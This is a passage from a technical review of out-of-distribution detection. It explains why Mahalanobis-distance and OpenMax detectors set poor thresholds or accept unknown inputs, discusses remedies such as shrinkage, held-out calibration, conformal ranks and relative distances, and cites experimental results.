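This is more than d because underestimating a variance raises its inverse more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true variance is 1, estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1, but their inverses, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33.

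With 2,000 features and 5,000 training examples, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 2,000 for the training examples and about 3,330 for new valid inputs. These correspond to distances of 44.7 and 57.7. The largest of the 5,000 training distances would be only about 46.7, so a detector with a Weibull curve fitted to the 20 largest would reject practically every valid input.

More data and a shared covariance each shrink the gap. The table shows results for 2,000 Gaussian features. The last column shows how many valid inputs a detector would reject with its threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances. That threshold should reject 5%.

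| Examples used for the covariance | Average squared distance of new inputs | Valid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one CIFAR-10 class) | 3,334 | nearly all |
| 20,000 | 2,222 | 95% |
| 50,000 (all of CIFAR-10) | 2,083 | 38% |
| 1.3 million (all of ImageNet) | 2,003 | 6% |

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes nearly solves the problem for a dataset the size of ImageNet, but not for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples. If a Weibull curve were fitted to the 20 largest distances in a CIFAR-10 class, 0.4% of the class's training examples would lie beyond the distance where the curve starts, but about 10% of new examples from the class would.

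The gap harms the threshold much more than the ranking because it lengthens the distances of known and unknown inputs alike. Suppose unknown inputs differ from a class only by a shift of 8 units. The AUROC would drop only slightly, from about 0.76 with the true covariance to about 0.71 with a covariance estimated from 5,000 examples. Someone who looked only at the AUROC might not notice that the detector rejects nearly everything at the planned threshold.

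Statisticians know the effect from other settings. *High-dimensional CLTs for individual Mahalanobis distances* (Holgersson and Dai) studies two closely related types of Mahalanobis distance. They behave alike in few dimensions but centre on different values when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the sample size.

### The gap in simulations and real networks

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this situation by drawing training and test points from the same Gaussian distribution. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training examples, they concluded that an unknown input could be distinguished from valid ones only if its distance was above 62. With 20,000 training examples, this threshold fell to 50. Both results agree with the formula, which gives average distances for valid inputs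 of 57.7 and 47.1.

They also tried a robust estimator, which computes the covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data so that outliers cannot distort it, but this widened the gap. The problem here is having too few examples for the number of features, whereas robust estimators protect against bad examples.

Maciejewski and colleagues then measured the gap on two networks. Their statistic is the difference between the average training distance and the average test distance, divided by the standard error of that difference. These are the averages over all classes:

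| Distance | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-101) | CIFAR-100 (DenseNet-169) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, separate covariance per class | 40.1 | 15.0 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Each feature divided by its own spread | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Euclidean | 8.9 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. If both sets of distances followed bell curves of equal width, a statistic of 40.1 would correspond to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between their means, and a threshold at the 95th percentile of training distances would reject roughly 40% of valid inputs. A statistic of 8.9 would correspond to a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, and the same threshold would reject about 9%. These rates are lower than in the Gaussian table because real distances vary more, so the same shift pushes fewer inputs past the threshold.

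The Euclidean row is the most informative because Euclidean distance involves no covariance matrix, and estimating a centre from 5,000 pictures introduces hardly any error. The test pictures still lie clearly farther out, so most of this remaining gap must come from the network.

No distance detected unknown inputs best in every test. With CIFAR-100 images as the unknown inputs to the ResNet, the AUROC was 0.874 for Euclidean distance, 0.859 for separate covariances and 0.782 for a shared covariance. The version with by far the largest gap ranked inputs better than the shared version, which again shows that a bad threshold doesn't imply a bad ranking.

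*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, recommends replacing Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours. This avoids estimating a covariance. The local outlier factor often did well in the 2022 tests, but on the CIFAR-100 network its AUROC against random noise was only 0.959, while both Mahalanobis versions detected the noise perfectly.

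### The network fits its training pictures too

Training adjusts the network's weights to separate the pictures in the training set, and it usually continues long after the network classifies most of them correctly. The feature vectors of those pictures end up packed around their class centres. The weights were not adjusted to fit a new picture of the same class, so its feature vector can fall farther from the centre.

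Bisgin and colleagues had to correct for this when they tuned OpenMax on ImageNet. Their version uses cosine distances between feature vectors, so it doesn't need to estimate a covariance. It moves the Weibull curve outward by multiplying every training distance by a constant before fitting. They tried multipliers of 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3, tail sizes from 10 to 1,000, and four values of α, on three sets of classes with three ways of training the network.

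In the nine resulting cases, the best multiplier ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 and was at least 2.0 in seven of them. The best tail size ranged from 250 to 1,000. Bisgin and colleagues saw no clear trend for most settings and concluded that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. They suspect the multiplier is needed because they fit the curves to the same images used to train the network.

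These multipliers measure the gap only indirectly. The search tried no value below 1.5, so it didn't test OpenMax with unaltered distances, and it selected 2.3, the highest value it tried, three times. The multiplier also interacts with the tail size. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training pictures per class, so a tail of 1,000 includes most of the class, and the curve starts among ordinary distances. A multiplier of 2 moves the curve back out, so the multiplier may partly be correcting for the large tail. The search also chose the settings using examples of unknown classes, which a user may not have.

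### How long should the tail be?

The tail size looks like a technical detail of the curve fit, but it also controls how many valid inputs the detector rejects. If the curve fits well and new inputs resemble the training examples, then:

share of valid inputs rejected = (1 − limit on the Weibull score) × tail size / number of training examples

With 1,300 examples and a rejection limit of 0.95, a tail of 20 rejects 0.08% of valid inputs, a tail of 100 rejects 0.4% and a tail of 1,000 rejects 3.8%. The rate rises because a longer tail starts the Weibull curve closer to the centre, so inputs reach the same score at a smaller distance.

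Bendale and Boult found this trade-off when they tested OpenMax with tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. With longer tails, OpenMax rejected more fooling images and more photographs of unknown classes, but above a tail size of 20 it rejected so many valid images that the F-measure fell.

Ge and colleagues found that G-OpenMax's accuracy on unknown inputs kept improving up to a tail size of 60 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but that large tails worked badly on the symbols of HASYv2. They suggest that the symbols are too varied for their generator to imitate well. Class size would be a simpler explanation. They trained on 60% of each class, which leaves about 4,200 examples of each digit but as few as 300 of a symbol. A tail of 60 is then 1.4% of a digit class, close to the 1.5% that Bendale and Boult's tail of 20 represents on ImageNet, but up to 20% of a symbol class.

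This is a reason to set the tail size as a percentage. Qiu and colleagues use 5% of each class, with a minimum of 10 examples, and report that this worked better than a fixed number on network traffic, though they give no figures. A percentage keeps the rejection rate similar across classes of different sizes. It does not remove the difference between the distances of training examples and those of new inputs, and no percentage suits every network, since Bisgin and colleagues preferred much longer tails.

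### Training examples that distort the fit

OpenMax discards only misclassified training examples, so those the network barely got right count as much as the rest. In *C2T-OpenMax*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in a system that identifies WiFi devices by small hardware imperfections that show up in the signal. To prepare it for new surroundings, they add training examples with simulated radio conditions and noise. The network classifies some of these correctly but with low confidence, because they look very different from the device's usual signal.

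Such examples can pull the class centre away from the typical members, which then lie farther from it. They can also lengthen the tail, which moves the Weibull curve outward. Zhang and colleagues mainly stress this second effect, which they say makes the detector accept unknown devices and confuse known ones.

They change OpenMax at two points. During training, they add a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and its class centre, which makes the classes more compact. Before computing the centres and fitting the curves, they discard every example to which the network gives a probability of 0.8 or less for its true class. They then fit each curve to the largest 5% of the remaining distances. With 12 known and 7 unknown devices, the results were:

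| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 83.60% | 0.902 |
| with compact classes | 88.25% | 0.953 |
| with confidence screening | 90.73% | 0.975 |
| with both | 95.91% | 0.991 |

Screening alone brought the larger gain, and it requires no retraining. In a separate test with 15 known and 4 unknown devices, the full method beat OpenMax in all eight groups of locations and came first in seven. At one location it raised accuracy from 69.18% to 90.26%. It did not come first in a place where signals reach the receiver by many reflected paths. Its accuracy there was 80.46%, compared with 79.64% for OpenMax and 84.32% and 86.37% for two methods that don't use Weibull curves.

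Accuracy here counts both correctly labelled known devices and correctly rejected unknown ones, so the figures don't show how many false rejections the method prevented. Screening could also add false rejections, because difficult new inputs fall farther out in the tail of a curve fitted only to easy examples. Zhang and colleagues chose their final probability threshold using held-out signals from known devices, which may have limited these added rejections.

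### Stabilising the covariance

When examples are scarce, shrinkage makes the covariance estimate more stable. It mixes the estimated matrix with a plain one that has the same variance in every direction:

shrunk covariance = (1 − a) × estimated covariance + a × average variance × identity matrix

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two directions have variances of 4 and 0.01, which average about 2. With a = 0.1, they become 3.8 and 0.21. A deviation of 0.5 in the narrow direction then adds 1.2 to the squared distance instead of 25. The shrunk matrix also has an inverse even when there are fewer examples than features. A user can fix a in advance or calculate it with the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which estimates the value that minimizes the expected squared error in the matrix.

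In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested shrinkage on chatbots that must recognise requests they were not built for. Their language model has 768 features. With three known kinds of request and five examples of each, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. With 150 kinds and ten examples of each (1,500 in all), the AUROC was 0.961 with or without shrinkage.

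Another of their experiments shows that the main problem was the covariance estimate. They trained a model on five examples per class and estimated the covariance from 60 examples, which gave an AUROC of 0.850. With the same training but about 30,000 examples for the covariance, the AUROC rose to 0.989. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples. The features of a barely trained model were good enough, but 60 examples were too few to estimate a covariance in 768 dimensions.

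These gains in ranking don't show that a threshold taken from training distances becomes accurate. Shrinkage also reduces the weight of low-variance directions, which carried most of the signal in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for a gauge-reading robot in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. They warn that an unstable covariance can make the Mahalanobis detector flag valid videos that merely look different. Shrinkage and reducing the number of dimensions both made the distance more stable, but they also made normal and unknown videos harder to tell apart.

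*ReMaD* drops the narrow directions. If it keeps 200 of 2,000 directions and uses 5,000 training examples, the average squared distance is 208 for new inputs and 200 for the training examples. This nearly eliminates the gap, but it also discards any useful information in the other 1,800 directions.

### Calibrating on held-out inputs

The most direct remedy is to measure distances on held-out known inputs, which played no part in training the network or estimating the covariance. The user computes the centres and the covariance from the training set as before, then fits the Weibull curve or takes the percentile from the held-out distances. This removes both causes of the gap. Bisgin and colleagues left this remedy for future work.

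If no data can be spared, a formula corrects for the covariance alone. Let T be a training example's squared distance, with the centre known. Had the example been left out of the covariance, its squared distance would have been:

(n − 1) × T/(n − T)

For T = 2,000 and n = 5,000, this gives 3,333, which is the average for new inputs. The correction takes almost no computation, but it cannot undo the network's closer fit to its training images than to new ones.

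Held-out inputs also allow a threshold with a guarantee, known as a conformal threshold. For a new input, count how many of the m held-out distances are at least as large as its own, and compute:

rank = (1 + that count)/(m + 1)

The detector rejects the input if the rank is at most the false-rejection rate the user can tolerate. If the new input is valid and exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely, the probability of rejecting it is no higher than that rate. This guarantee doesn't require Gaussian features, so it holds for the heavy-tailed features that Müller and Hein found in some networks. But the guarantee is lost if conditions change, for example if there is glare on a gauge when every held-out video was clear.

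Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply such ranks to a system that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. They show that rejection rates can differ widely between kinds of box even when the average rate is correct. With a single ranking for all boxes and a target of 5%, the share of valid objects rejected ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% on one dataset, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the picture, and reached 36.6% on another. Lee and colleagues therefore rank each box only against others of similar size and edge contact, after correcting for the remaining effect of size. This narrowed the range to 0.8% to 7.5% on the first dataset and 2.6% to 5.8% on the second.

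Some groups still exceed 5%, possibly because the comparison boxes come from pictures the detector was trained on. Lee and colleagues addressed the covariance problem by using separate pictures for the covariance and the ranking, but they note that boxes from training pictures need not be exchangeable with new ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each class takes a lot of held-out data. The rank cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1), so a false-rejection rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out examples per class. With 98, the lowest possible rank is 1.01%, so the detector would never reject anything. A rate of 0.1% requires 999 examples. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the rate can't go below about 2%. Ho and colleagues calibrated on 45 videos of successful readings and 37 of known failures, which limits the rates to at least 2.2% and 2.6%.

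Even 99 examples give only a rough threshold. The detector rejects any input whose distance exceeds the largest of the 99, and that largest distance varies a lot from one set of 99 examples to the next. The rejection rate for valid inputs averages 1% over many such sets, but it exceeds 2% for about one set in seven.

A tail model could be worth its extra assumptions here. A curve fitted to the largest distances among a class's 50 held-out examples can set a threshold for rejecting 1% of valid inputs, which counting cannot do with so few examples. The user gives up the guarantee that counting provides and relies on the curve having the right shape slightly beyond the data. Alternatively, the user can divide each distance by the typical held-out distance for its class and pool all the classes. ImageNet's validation set would then supply 50,000 distances, enough to set a 0.1% rejection rate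 without a curve. That rate would hold only on average, however, and some classes could have many more valid inputs rejected than others.

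## Why are some unknown inputs accepted?

In one of the failures Bendale and Boult published, a network trained on streetcars but not subway trains receives a photograph of a subway train. Softmax labels it a streetcar with probability 0.52. OpenMax should reject the photograph, but it assigns the same label with probability 0.64.

OpenMax can raise the top class's probability when an input lies at an ordinary distance from that class's centre but unusually far from the centres of the next-highest classes. For example, softmax gives the top class 51% when the logits are 10, 9.5 and 9. If the top class has a Weibull score of 0 and the other two have scores of 0.3, OpenMax with α = 3 lowers only the other two logits, and the top class's probability rises to 81%.

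Bendale and Boult consider such mistakes inevitable because many of their unknown classes are closely related to known ones. They expect OpenMax to accept most unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of a known class. A stricter limit would not solve this. If a subway train lies as far from the streetcar centre as the median streetcar does, any limit that rejects the train also rejects at least half of the streetcars.

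### Far from the training data, or from a different source?

Li and colleagues argue that better tuning cannot fix these failures. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but a feature-based detector measures whether the input's feature vector lies far from those seen in training. This distance reveals unknown inputs only if the network gives them unusual features, which ordinary training does not ensure. Li and colleagues therefore call using such classifiers for detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

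A distance can fail to reject an unknown input in two ways. The input's features may be indistinguishable from those of known inputs, or they may differ in a few directions while the distance also adds up many irrelevant ones.

### Indistinguishable features

To demonstrate overlap, Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on the CIFAR-10 classes for aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly, but with dogs as the unknown inputs, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. In a plot of the two directions of greatest variance, the dogs cover almost the same area as the cats. Any animal-like feature is enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so training didn't require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs.

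Using the logits instead would not help, because the network computes them from these same features. OpenMax combines logits with distances, but both depend on the features, so it cannot recover a difference that the features lack.

Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also measured the overlap in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of known inputs from those of unknown inputs, and tested it on held-out pictures from both groups. Real detectors have no examples of the unknown inputs, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as the upper limit for any feature-based score, and its shortfall from 1 as irreducible error.

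The shortfall was largest on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes that do not overlap with the 1,000 known ones. The shortfall there exceeded 5 percentage points even for the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 (a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a huge collection of pictures). Performance improved with network size, but very slowly.

The oracle is a useful benchmark, but it is not a strict upper limit. A linear classifier detects a shift in some direction, while the Mahalanobis distance also responds to a change in spread. If the unknown class from the earlier example, with 10% more variance in every direction, had the same average as the known inputs, the best linear classifier would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the Mahalanobis distance would reach 0.98. The oracle beat every detector in Li and colleagues' scaling tests, so the problem may rarely arise in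 practice. Still, "irreducible" is too strong a word for an error measured with a linear classifier.

### Irrelevant directions

Even when the features do differ, a detector's designers can't know in advance which difference to look for. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for known inputs and at 2 for unknown inputs. With that knowledge, one could rank inputs by the feature itself and get an AUROC of 0.92. Ranking by distance from the known centre, which treats both sides alike, gives 0.86. If the unknown inputs had a mean of −2 instead, distance would still give 0.86, but ranking by the feature would give 0.08.

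Not knowing the direction in which an unknown class differs from the known ones matters little with one feature, but with thousands, the distance also includes random variation in all the other directions. In the earlier example with 2,048 features, a trained classifier would have separated an unknown class almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis detector accepted more than half of it.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on two ResNets and two vision transformers. They computed the principal directions of the known and unknown features together, tried keeping only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions with the largest variance, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the detector's gap to the oracle.

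The gain depends on having the unknown inputs when choosing the directions, and directions that improve detection of one kind of unknown input can worsen detection of another. On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. The experiment shows that the features contained useful information, but it does not show how to find that information from known inputs alone.

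Fitting the known data more closely does not necessarily make unknown inputs easier to detect. Using features from a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance. As they did this, the Gaussian model fitted held-out known images progressively worse, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. This is the opposite of the earlier result for house numbers, where scaling by the covariance helped.

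*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap between supervised classifiers and detectors that use the same features. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown inputs, a linear classifier given labelled examples of both reached an AUROC of 0.953. The paper also tested two detectors, one using Mahalanobis distance and the other using distance to the nearest training examples, and the better one reached 0.635. It also proves that, for Gaussian classes that differ only in their means, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC depends on the size of the shift, measured in units of spread, and not on its direction.

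Across 19 settings with text, documents and images, the gap was close to zero for some far unknowns, mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for near unknowns, and 0.29 in the worst case. Most of these comparisons are less controlled than the CIFAR one because the supervised classifier used 77 measurements of how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, while the best detector usually used the ordinary features.

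Sometimes a detector accepts an "unknown" input because the input is actually known. Balachandran found that one test on office documents treated memos as unknown although the network had trained on them. On that test, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555, and a detector based on the 77 measurements had 0.326, far below chance. Retraining the network without memos raised these to 0.937 and 0.911. Some widely used ImageNet tests have a similar problem. According to an earlier audit that Balachandran cites, more than half of their pictures show objects from known classes.

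### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, try to remove irrelevant directions without seeing any unknown inputs. They subtract a second distance, measured to the training data as a whole:

relative distance to a class = squared Mahalanobis distance to the class centre − squared Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all training data

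The second distance, the marginal Mahalanobis distance from Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests, ignores the class labels. The detector computes the relative distance to every class and keeps the smallest. This ranks an input by how much higher the closest class's density is at that point than the density of the training data overall.

Ren and colleagues arrived at this by examining a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unknown inputs. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the unknown inputs were clearly farther out than the known ones. In the remaining directions the two groups were equally far out, but those directions contributed much of the total distance and hid the difference. Subtracting the second distance reduced their contribution to nearly zero, and the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

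The cancellation follows from how the two covariances are related:

covariance of all training data = shared covariance + covariance of the class centres

After whitening with the shared covariance, the centres of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions. In every other direction, the centres coincide and the two covariances are equal, so the direction contributes equally to both of an input's distances and cancels when they are subtracted. With 100 classes, the relative distance therefore depends on at most 99 directions.

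This correction makes the relative distance much better at detecting some unknown inputs and useless for others. Suppose the unknown class that lies 10 units from the nearest known centre is in a space of 2,048 features, with 21 known classes whose centres are far apart and span 20 directions. If the 10-unit offset lies within those 20 directions, then at a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, the relative distance accepts almost none of the unknown ones, while the plain distance accepts more than half. If the offset lies in the other 2,028 directions, the relative distance does no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5, while the plain distance reaches 0.86. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that house numbers stand out mainly in directions that barely separate the known classes, so correcting for near unknowns may lose information about far ones.

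Ren and colleagues tested near unknowns only. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Network | Known and unknown inputs | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, no pretraining | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Vision transformer, then fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, pretrained only | chatbot requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
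| BERT, then fine-tuned | chatbot requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | bacterial DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 |

BERT is a language model, and fine-tuning means further training a pretrained network on the known classes. The relative distance helped most when the network had never trained on the known classes. After fine-tuning, it was slightly worse in two of the rows above. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that do not separate classes, so the subtraction has little left to cancel.

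Their DNA results are an exception, since the relative distance still helped a great deal after fine-tuning. As the convolutional network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The plain Mahalanobis distance detects near unknowns poorly on some networks, so part of the relative distance's gain only makes up for that weakness. On the Wide ResNet, the top softmax probability scored 0.801, just below the relative distance's 0.810. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports that the plain distance performs poorly on near unknowns with a small ResNet.

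Later tests on ImageNet show the same pattern as the table. Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains on networks pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. On 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, the plain and relative distances both averaged an FPR95 of 37.2%, but the relative distance's FPR95 was 2.5 percentage points lower on one DeiT3 network and 2.7 points higher on one EVA-02 network.

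Li and colleagues tested both distances against ImageNet-OOD. The relative distance helped on ResNets, but on vision transformers it made almost no difference or made results worse. Using the unknown inputs to choose directions worked better than the relative distance on every network. The relative distance assumes that unknown inputs differ from known ones in the same directions in which known classes differ from each other. This is reasonable for near unknowns, but we cannot confirm it using known inputs.

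### Networks trained on one kind of picture

ImageNet and CIFAR contain many kinds of pictures, but a medical or industrial classifier may be trained only on pictures from one microscope or camera. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call such training data single-domain and argue that it produces particularly poor features for detecting unknown inputs. If every training picture shows stained tissue, the features that distinguish tissue slides from other pictures are the same for all classes, so they don't help with classification and training tends to suppress them. The network can then give a satellite photograph much the same features as a tissue slide.

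Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and yoga poses. In six of the eight, the effective number of directions in which the features varied was within 15% of the number of classes, although each feature vector has 2,048 entries. In the other two datasets, rocks and household waste, pictures within each class differ widely, and the features varied in many more directions.

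Their theorem gives conditions under which the distances from known and unknown inputs to their nearest training examples follow nearly the same distribution. Unknown inputs must resemble known ones in the few directions that separate the classes, and both groups must have almost no variation in the other directions. The theorem uses Euclidean distance, but Yang and colleagues extend the argument to a Mahalanobis distance with a shrunk covariance, because shrinkage limits how much the distance can magnify differences in directions with little variation.

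The condition assumes most of the conclusion, since inputs with nearly the same features must have nearly the same distances. How often real networks satisfy it matters more. Yang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the collapse is usually incomplete. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six strongly affected datasets, the features of unknown inputs still varied more than those of known inputs in directions that don't separate the classes.

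Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen copy of DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training picture, they take the teacher's feature vector and remove the directions that separate the known classes. The new network learns to predict what remains while learning to classify. They discard the teacher after training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before. The remedy changes how the network trains, so it is not a post-hoc method.

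Yang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round from the usual definition. The figures below are the share of *known* inputs that the Mahalanobis detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of unknown inputs, averaged over the eight datasets:

| Network | Unknown inputs from other domains | Held-out classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
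| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned with teacher-guided training | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The DINOv2 rows are the most direct evidence for the collapse. The frozen network detects pictures from other domains with an error of 1.1%, and ordinary fine-tuning on a single domain raises that error to 22.3%. But fine-tuning lowers the error on held-out classes from 81.2% to 68.3%, presumably because learning to separate some tissue types helps to separate others. Teacher-guided training recovers part of the lost sensitivity on ResNet-50 but very little on DINOv2, where the teacher and the new network start from the same features.

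Even with the remedy, a ResNet-50 detector that catches 95% of held-out classes rejects more than half of its valid inputs. Yang and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved. A hospital would face it if a new tissue type appeared on its usual slides.

### What richer features can and cannot settle

The frozen DINOv2 result also counts against the strongest reading of Li and colleagues' argument. The detector uses a plain Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2 features and separates many unknown inputs from known ones, even though it was given no examples of the unknowns. Fort and colleagues made a similar case for near unknowns four years before Li and colleagues' paper. Using the same distance with transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, they raised the best published AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 0.85 to 0.96.

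Pretraining on ImageNet-21k may have already trained the network's features on classes that are unknown to its final classifier. ImageNet-21k covers the common animals and vehicles that make up CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found direct signs of this effect on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k showed an abrupt improvement in detecting these images, while their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

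Pretraining without labels still helps, but less than pretraining with labels. When Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained without labels, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.888. It reached 0.931 with a transformer pretrained with labels, which they stopped early so that its accuracy was similar. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, report 0.999 for features learned without labels from CIFAR-10, but their unknown inputs were house numbers. Older detectors already found these far unknowns with AUROCs above 0.99, so the result is little evidence about similar classes such as dogs and cats.

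In another experiment, Fort and colleagues gave a simple classifier one example picture of each unknown class, and the AUROC rose to 0.987. With ten pictures per class, it reached 0.995. The pretrained features therefore contained almost all the information needed to separate known from unknown classes, contrary to the view that a classifier's features cannot reveal unknown classes. But the plain distance had not used all of that information, and a few examples of the unknown inputs were enough to find the rest, as Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant directions would predict.

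The evidence supports the claim that training on known classes does not guarantee features that expose an unknown input, and that known inputs alone are not enough to tell whether a given network has them. This is narrower than "misspecified, with no easy fix", and Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining on many classes as useful. With pretraining, Fort and colleagues reached a high AUROC on one pair of datasets, but that does not guarantee similar performance on an unknown class that resembles a known one more closely. Results also differ between networks for reasons other than missing features, and Müller and Hein trace much of the variation to differences in the lengths of feature vectors.

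### Why a better tail model does not help

A Weibull curve's only input is a distance computed from the network's features, so it cannot recover information that the network has discarded. Suppose that 60% of dogs produce feature vectors with the same distribution as those of cats. Any detector that accepts 95% of cats must then accept 95% of those dogs, which is 57% of all dogs. Its AUROC for separating dogs from cats cannot exceed 0.70, even if it ranks all the other dogs perfectly. This limit applies to any function of the features, including a Weibull curve, a generalised Pareto distribution and a percentile. A different tail model can reject more of the dogs that resemble cats only by rejecting more cats as well.

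There is more room to reduce errors caused by irrelevant directions, but the tail model can't do this because the distance has already added all the directions into one number. A different distance can help, as the relative Mahalanobis distance does when its assumption about the directions is correct. More training data can also help when the covariance estimate is poor, as in the simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues. If the network gives dogs the same features as cats, more pictures of cats would not help. The network would need to learn different features from data that require it to distinguish the two.

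## Why does the same detector work on one network and fail on another?

The Mahalanobis detector can do worse on a more accurate network. Müller and Hein tested it on networks that recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using NINCO, a set of photographs cleaned to exclude those classes, as the unknown inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, the detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO photographs on SwinV2, a transformer with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy, but only 31.3% on a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy.

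A third network helps narrow down the cause. The vision transformer on which the detector works better was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation. The third network, augreg2, has the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but its final training on ImageNet used a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, yet the detector accepts 69.8% of the NINCO photographs, a gap that neither the architecture nor the pretraining can explain.

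### Long vectors look unknown and short ones look known

The detector treats every class as a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. In such a cloud with many dimensions, all feature vectors have nearly the same length (or norm), because the squared length stays close to its average:

average squared length = squared length of the class centre + sum of the variances in all directions

Suppose a network has 1,024 features, as SwinV2 does. Each feature has a variance of 1 within a class, and the class centre has length 20. The average squared length of a feature vector in that class is then 400 + 1,024 = 1,424, which corresponds to a length of 37.7. About 95% of the class would have lengths between 36.2 and 39.3.

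Müller and Hein sampled feature vectors from the Gaussians that the detector fits to SwinV2's features, and compared their lengths with those of the feature vectors of real training images. The real lengths vary far more than the sampled ones, both within and between classes, and their distribution has a heavy tail. For the augreg transformer, the real lengths are distributed roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

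The classes also differ in spread. Müller and Hein measured the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, squared it, and averaged the squares over all directions and classes. SwinV2 scored 0.26, so a class's variance typically differs from the shared one by about 50%. The augreg transformer scored 0.05, a typical difference of 22%.

On SwinV2, the Mahalanobis distance grows with the length of the feature vector, whether the input is known or unknown. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the unknown photographs by a constant and left those of the known photographs unchanged. The detector rejected every unknown photograph when they doubled the vectors, and accepted every one when they halved the vectors or shrank them to zero.

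The detector probably accepts a vector of zeros as a known input because typical members of a class lie in a shell far from their own centre. In the example with 1,024 features, the shell is about 32 units from the centre, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the class is at 33.1. The zero vector is only 20 units from the centre, so it passes. The detector rejects an unknown input that lies 36 units from the centre, at right angles to the line between the centre and the origin. Halving that input's feature vector reduces the distance to 20.6, well inside the threshold, while doubling it increases the distance to 74.7.

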